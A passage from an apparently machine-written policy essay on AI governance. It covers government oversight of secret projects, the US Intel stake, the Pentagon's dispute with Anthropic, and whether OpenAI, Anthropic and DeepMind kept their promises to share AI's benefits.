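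There is little sign that the people in charge used this secrecy to get rich. The chemical company DuPont, which built the plant in Washington State, took a fee of one dollar above its costs. But the secrecy let officials control what others could know. In July 1945, 70 scientists signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the country had first refused publicly announced surrender terms. General Groves held the petition back, and Truman did not receive it before the bombing.

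In 1946 Congress created a joint committee with a legal right to full and current information about atomic energy. It became one of the most powerful committees Congress has had, but it did not exist until after the United States had dropped the first atomic bombs. A similar committee for a secret AI project would have to exist before the project gained a decisive lead.

### Staff who serve themselves

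The evidence on agency staff is limited. Nobody seems to have compared security agencies across many countries the way Ross compared oil producers, and the known cases are mostly ones that somebody caught.

In 2013 the inspector general of the US National Security Agency reported 12 confirmed cases since 2003 in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, often to spy on partners or former partners. That is a small number for such a large agency, but several cases were discovered only because the person responsible confessed.

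The CIA's inspector general found in 2014 that five employees had improperly accessed computer files used by Senate staff investigating the agency's treatment of prisoners. A CIA-appointed review board recommended no punishment. J. Edgar Hoover kept files on politicians and ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, until he died in office. Congress has since limited FBI directors to ten years.

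State ownership of a company doesn't guarantee that its money reaches the public. Bernard Mommer, an oil economist, argued that managers of Venezuela's state oil company bought foreign refineries and sold them cheap crude partly to keep profits out of their own government's reach. The managers said they needed secure customers, and Mommer later joined Chávez's government, so neither account is neutral. At Petrobras, Brazil's state oil company, executives took bribes from contractors and passed some of the money to political parties. The company wrote off about $2 billion as the cost of the corruption.

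These examples show that insiders can mislead the people supposed to supervise them, but not how often they do so. The Petrobras case also suggests that politicians and staff may find it easier to share the proceeds than to compete for them.

### What Americans have gained from Intel

The US government's stake in Intel is an early test of whether public ownership of a technology company benefits the public. Under an August 2025 deal, the government would receive 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, or $8.9 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *US government stake in Intel has jumped 300% to US$36 billion*. The money came from grants the government had already awarded to Intel, so taxpayers got shares for money they would otherwise have given away. Filings from a shareholder's lawsuit suggest that Intel may not have had much choice, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's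 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026).

The stake's value has swung widely. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) gives the last two values below. The amounts per person assume 340 million Americans.

| Date | Value of the stake | Per American |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 (price paid) | $8.9 billion | $26 |
| 24 April 2026 | $36 billion | $106 |
| 22 June 2026 | $61 billion | $179 |
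| 6 November 2026 | $24 billion | $71 |

By November the public had made about $15 billion on paper, assuming the government eventually receives the third of the shares still in escrow. Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism* that a rise in share prices provides no money to spend until the owner sells, and that technology companies pay few dividends. Selling usually means giving up influence too, though the government has little of it to lose at Intel, where it has no board seat. By default, money from a sale would go to the Treasury for Congress to spend, and no law reserves any of it for citizens.

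Asianet Newsable's *Washington Has Quietly Built A Stock Portfolio That Nobody Can Size*, which relays an investigation by Fortune, reports that no agency keeps a full list of what the government owns. At least four agencies hold stakes, and only one of them has clear legal authority to do so. No federal budget document shows the gain from Intel. When the government bought shares in banks after the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created a special inspector general to oversee the purchases, but nobody has that job now.

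Accounts in Trump's name began buying Intel shares in March, months after the deal. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House told Fortune that a trust managed by his children holds his assets. So the Intel stake is not evidence that a ruling group has taken public money. But Americans would find it much harder than Norwegians would to notice if someone did divert gains from one of these stakes.

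### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play in overseeing AI, so its report is due around the beginning of February.

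The Force doesn't build or own AI, so it is far from a national project, but it is the body most likely to shape one. Congress did not create it, and KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) notes that Congress has passed no broad law on AI. No statute therefore specifies what the Force must disclose.

Congress can still put pressure on the Force. All four leaders hold other posts that require Senate confirmation, so committees can call them to testify, and Congress controls their agencies' budgets. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas. The White House could resist by claiming that advice to the president is confidential, and a court fight over that claim might outlast the Force's work. Even so, Congress is in a better position than it was in 1944, because it knows the Force exists.

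### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies the government can refuse an order that an agency would have to follow, and Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon shows how much the ability to refuse matters.

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. It argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control.

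On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to drop its restrictions on Claude. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without them. Anthropic refused. Trump then told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

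#### The government's side

Hegseth mainly argued that the president and the American people should control the armed forces, not "unelected tech executives". This is the democratic case for national control, and it is persuasive for decisions made in the middle of a war. Michael also reported that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call and ask its permission if the Pentagon ever needed an exception. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank allied with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but shouldn't keep control over lawful military uses of a system that a mission depends on.

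The argument is weaker for surveillance. A government that watches its own citizens on a huge scale could learn who its critics are, and so weaken the elections that are supposed to give it authority. Congress could ban such surveillance, but it hasn't passed a law written for what AI can do.

#### The rulings

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, and two courts reached different results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it, that it had given the company no chance to respond first, and that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors cut all ties with Anthropic.

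The government's conduct undermined its claim that Anthropic was dangerous. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic's chief executive that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority thought this law covers a supplier whose product might fail to cooperate, even if the supplier means no harm. The dissenting judge thought it requires malicious intent. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon exclude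 Claude from its own work and its contractors' work for it, but not from the rest of the government.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would let any administration punish companies it disliked. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

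#### What refusing achieved

Anthropic survived and went public in November at a value of almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But within weeks Lin had blocked the measures in the case before her, and the company gave evidence that they would have reduced its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A smaller company, or one without a court's protection, might have given in.

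The refusal did not keep the Pentagon from getting advanced AI. *Google DeepMind Engineers Quit Over Military AI* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has cleared Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and several other companies for its classified networks. Some of them have obtained similar limits on paper. *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. Google's agreement rules out both uses unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control", which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

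Outsiders can't easily tell whether the military respects any of these limits. Lin found that Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. The company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not change or switch off a model after delivering it.

Americans may have benefited most from learning what the Pentagon had asked for. They learned this because Anthropic, as a separate company, could publish its objections and take the government to court. A company with no close competitor would have had more leverage, but the government would have had a stronger reason to compel it. The Cairo Review predicts that the state's position will harden once a model becomes strategically indispensable.

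A national project would have no company that could refuse the government's demands. Engineers could still resign, as several at Google DeepMind have done over its military contracts. Those engineers could explain their reasons to the BBC, but an engineer who left a classified government project might go to prison for doing the same.

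## Whether AI companies have kept their promises to benefit everyone

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon because the government didn't run it. That independence also lets it break its promises to the rest of the world, unless somebody outside the company can stop it. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are the closest real examples of altruistic projects. The founders of all three said that advanced AI should benefit everyone, and all three came to depend on investors or a parent company for money.

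### OpenAI's promises before 2023

OpenAI started in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its founding statement, it said it would try to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It also said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Its backers, including Altman and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, said they had committed $1 billion. By OpenAI's account, the non-profit eventually received about $130 million in donations.

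OpenAI's Delaware certificate of incorporation said the organization did not exist for anyone's private gain. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce that commitment because they supervise charities in their states. The people OpenAI was supposed to benefit could not enforce it, and American courts rarely let donors sue over how a charity uses their gifts.

OpenAI's promise of openness was weaker than it sounded. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, wrote to the others that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that "Open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and Musk agreed. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size or training data.

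By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that they would need billions of dollars, and they began negotiating over a for-profit company. In September, Sutskever and Greg Brockman emailed Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI was meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Demis Hassabis of DeepMind might create. They also asked Altman why he cared so much about being chief executive. The talks collapsed, and Musk left the board in February 2018. His co-founders checked him by refusing his terms. Outsiders could enforce nothing at this stage and didn't see the emails until Musk sued years later.

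OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018. Dario Amodei, then its vice president for research, wrote most of it, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. In the Charter, OpenAI says that its primary fiduciary duty (a duty to act in someone else's interests) is to humanity, and that it will avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". It also makes the unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, cares about safety and is close to building AGI first, which would typically mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and it has never publicly said that one does. The Charter isn't a contract, so no outsider could sue OpenAI for breaking it.

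OpenAI's profit cap was a more precise promise. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm controlled by its non-profit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, later investors would have lower caps, and everything above the caps would go to the non-profit. No other leading AI company has come as close to a windfall clause. However, the cap was a term in private agreements, which the parties could renegotiate without asking the public. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double it about every four years.

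### The board that couldn't keep Altman out

OpenAI's directors had no duty to make money for shareholders, and on 17 November 2023 they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft and other investors pressed them to reverse the decision, as did the staff, who held shares in a company worth more than $80 billion. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of the 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the causes of the dispute are still contested, though an independent review found a breakdown in trust.

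OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but using it might have left the non-profit in control of a company with no engineers. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral student there, compare the episode to a dispute at Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value in the boycotts and disinvestment that followed, then gave the licensee permanent rights to sell the ice cream.

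In both cases, people got around the directors by moving what the directors were supposed to protect. Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission", because Altman stayed while they and several safety researchers left. That may be too harsh, since the directors explained very little to the staff and the public, and a better-prepared board might have won. But a board that needs the staff's cooperation can't rely on its legal powers alone.

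### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its non-profit give up control of the for-profit arm. It dropped the idea in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In September its chairman wrote that the non-profit would keep control and receive a stake worth more than $100 billion (Taylor 2025, *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*). In October the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of it, worth roughly $130 billion. The Foundation could receive more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold over 15 years.

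The new structure abolished the profit cap, and whether the Foundation gained from this depends on how much the company eventually earns. Suppose private holders could have taken at most *C* under the old caps, and the company pays out *V* in total. The Foundation would have received *V* − *C* under the old structure, if *V* was larger than *C*, and it receives 0.26*V* under the new one. The old structure is better for it once *V* is more than about 1.35 times *C*. If the caps added up to $1 trillion (an invented figure) and the company paid out $10 trillion, the Foundation would get $2.6 trillion instead of $9 trillion. So the Foundation gave up most of its claim on enormous profits, the case the cap was designed for, in return for a much better claim if OpenAI is merely very successful.

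The attorneys general attached conditions to the restructuring:

- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the company from releasing a model.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
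- The company must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

These are the strongest terms outsiders have ever been able to enforce against OpenAI. But those outsiders are the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who together answer to about 40 million people, or 0.5 percent of humanity. The terms also deal much more with safety than with who should receive the gains. Fried doubts that the Foundation will restrain the company, because nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board and, he says, Altman chose them. He also thinks that if the terms made it harder to sell shares to the public, OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax them.

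The Foundation promised to spend $25 billion, with no deadline, on curing diseases and on protecting society from AI's risks. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. That is a lot for a new foundation but less than 1 percent of its $130 billion stake. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets a year, which would be $6.5 billion on a stake that size. In the Foundation's defence, shares in a company that hasn't gone public are hard to spend.

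Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned the charitable mission he had funded. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, although former directors had testified that Altman misled them. Musk had a conflict of interest because he owned a rival AI company, but he had also given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars and could afford a long lawsuit. Most people whom OpenAI's Charter promises to benefit would have a weaker claim and could not afford to pursue it.

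### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The attorneys general can enforce their conditions only if they learn of breaches, and they may depend on employees to report them. In May 2024 *Vox* reported that people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise it. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was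 how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company needs to protect its secrets, some of which would be dangerous in the wrong hands. But even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators. Three people who disagree with management don't have the power that more than 700 employees had in 2023, when they acted together to reverse a board decision.

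### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation, so its directors have more freedom than most to refuse a profitable deal. A law professor quoted in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* contrasts them with Twitter's directors, who could hardly turn down Musk's high offer even if they thought he was the wrong owner. But the intended beneficiaries can't sue if the directors neglect them. Delaware law gives that right only to shareholders who own at least 2 percent of the company or, if it is listed, at least $2 million of its stock, whichever is less.

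Anthropic's founders therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees choose their own successors and are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The 2023 plan was for the Trust to elect one of the company's five directors at first and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). It now has the right to elect and remove four of seven. The Trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it could choose directors who would.

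The Trust has not always had a majority in practice. In October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the Trust's four board seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie.

#### Who can overrule the Trust

From the start, a large enough majority of shareholders could change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. The Trust's designers called this "a kind of failsafe", and the required majority was to grow as the technology became more powerful. An earlier version of the company's charter set one threshold at 85 percent of the voting power, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. AI Lab Watch also argued, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that Anthropic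 had never shown the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. By October 2026 the charter contained no way to override the Trust, so a writer called loops concluded that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic hasn't published.

Fried thinks the override is an advantage because trustees who know that investors can remove them won't go too far. That makes the structure more stable, but it also makes the Trust least useful when the public's interests and the investors' differ most.

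Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 18 November 2026. Its prospectus, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* summarises, divides the company's shares into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | The seven founders, through one share | 50.1% on general matters | No |
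| T | The Trust, through one share | Elects four of seven directors | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |

Anthropic's seven founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share, so four people can settle any general question put to shareholders. Power is less concentrated than at SpaceX, which Musk controls, but the seven are old colleagues and two are siblings. The prospectus calls them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

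The sale also changed who could overrule the Trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders do so if the employees support them. Managers and staff defeated OpenAI's board in 2023 by threatening to leave, which Anthropic's would not need to do. One advantage of the arrangement is that employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which gives the most generous employees the most say. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

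Investors who buy the new shares therefore get income but little power, and the people Anthropic says it wants to benefit get neither unless they buy shares.

#### What the founders have promised to give away

Anthropic's founders have pledged to donate 80 percent of their equity, a gift worth about $112 billion at the offer price of $83 a share, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That would leave each of them with about $4 billion. Anthropic will also put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund, and it matches shares that employees give to charity. Altogether, about 20 percent of the company's shares are meant for public purposes (The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*).

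At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all promised shares, so a 20 percent stake would be worth $300 billion, or about $37 for each person in the world. If everyone received an equal part of that stake, Anthropic's profits would be spread more evenly than those of a US national project that gave foreigners a twentieth of its gains. But the donors will choose the recipients. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that at least one founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, is also preparing for large gifts.

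Outsiders have little way to enforce these promises. Anthropic will wholly own the public benefit fund and hasn't yet said who will run it. The board may add another 2 percent of the company's shares each time the company's value rises by half above some baseline, but it doesn't have to. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AP that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". It is too early to say whether people will keep these promises, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring.

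### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board for DeepMind's technology, but never publicly named the members. DeepMind's founders then spent years asking for more autonomy. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had sought, among other things, a legal structure of the kind non-profits use, because they thought a single company shouldn't control such powerful AI. DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the talks.

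DeepMind had little to bargain with against Google. In 2019 it was losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. The founders could have resigned, but Google would have kept the models, computers and patents. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Neither the ethics board nor the pledge gave outsiders an enforceable right to object.

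### The companies' defence

The companies' best defence is that they couldn't have built advanced AI without investors. OpenAI's donors gave about $130 million in total. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $70 billion of that is due within a year, nearly as much as the Gates Foundation's endowment. A laboratory that relied on donations would have fallen far behind and would now have few gains to share and little influence over how others build AI.

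Critics reply that the companies needed so much money because they chose to compete at the frontier. In its Charter, OpenAI had considered helping a careful rival instead. In April 2025 a group that included former OpenAI employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton published an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, urging the attorneys general to protect the non-profit's control. They were concerned that money for charity would not make up for losing a say over AGI. The companies might answer that staying out of the race would only have left it to less careful people. That is possible but hard to test, and every competitor can make the same argument.

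It is easier to verify that companies have provided cheap access. OpenAI said in September that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and most ChatGPT users pay nothing. In November 2025 it began offering people in India a free year of a paid subscription. A free tutor or translator may already be worth more to many families than the $37 they would get from Anthropic's charitable shares. But free users generally get less capable models or less use of the best ones, and a company can change the terms at any time. Google and others were making similar offers in India, so competition for customers explains this generosity at least as well as the Charter does.

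The charitable holdings are also very large. By one estimate from May, leading American AI companies could finance at least $37 billion a year in extra philanthropy. That is less than an eighth of what ending extreme poverty would cost, but more than most governments give in foreign aid. OpenAI has also proposed a public wealth fund. Musk responded to Anthropic's fund by recommending "giving the shares directly to the public". This would take the choice of causes away from the donors, and he hasn't made the same offer with his own companies.

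### Which promises lasted

The promises that have lasted longest are those that someone with power had a reason to defend. OpenAI's non-profit still controls the company on paper because two attorneys general could have blocked the restructuring. Free access has lasted because the companies want users. OpenAI dropped its profit cap, which investors opposed and nobody with power had a reason to defend. Most of the people who might have gained from a huge surplus didn't know the cap existed. Openness disappeared even sooner, because it helped competitors and nobody could demand it. The companies have all kept the general aim of benefiting humanity, but it is vague enough to fit almost any decision.

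Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, told AP that the real test will come when public benefit becomes costly. That hasn't really happened yet with promises to share money. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and no AI company has had profits as large as those the profit cap was meant to capture. The record therefore gives better evidence about how companies revise promises while raising money than about what they would do with profits that large.

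The sample is also narrow, because all three companies needed outside money. A laboratory with a large endowment would have had no investors to satisfy, and might have kept its profit cap and its openness. But nobody has offered an endowment large enough to pay for frontier AI, so companies like these are a fair test of the altruistic projects that people can build. They are a poorer test of what would happen after one succeeded. A project that could support itself with its own AI would no longer need investors, so sincere founders would be freer to share. It would also have less need of its customers, employees and host government, who have made companies keep their promises so far.
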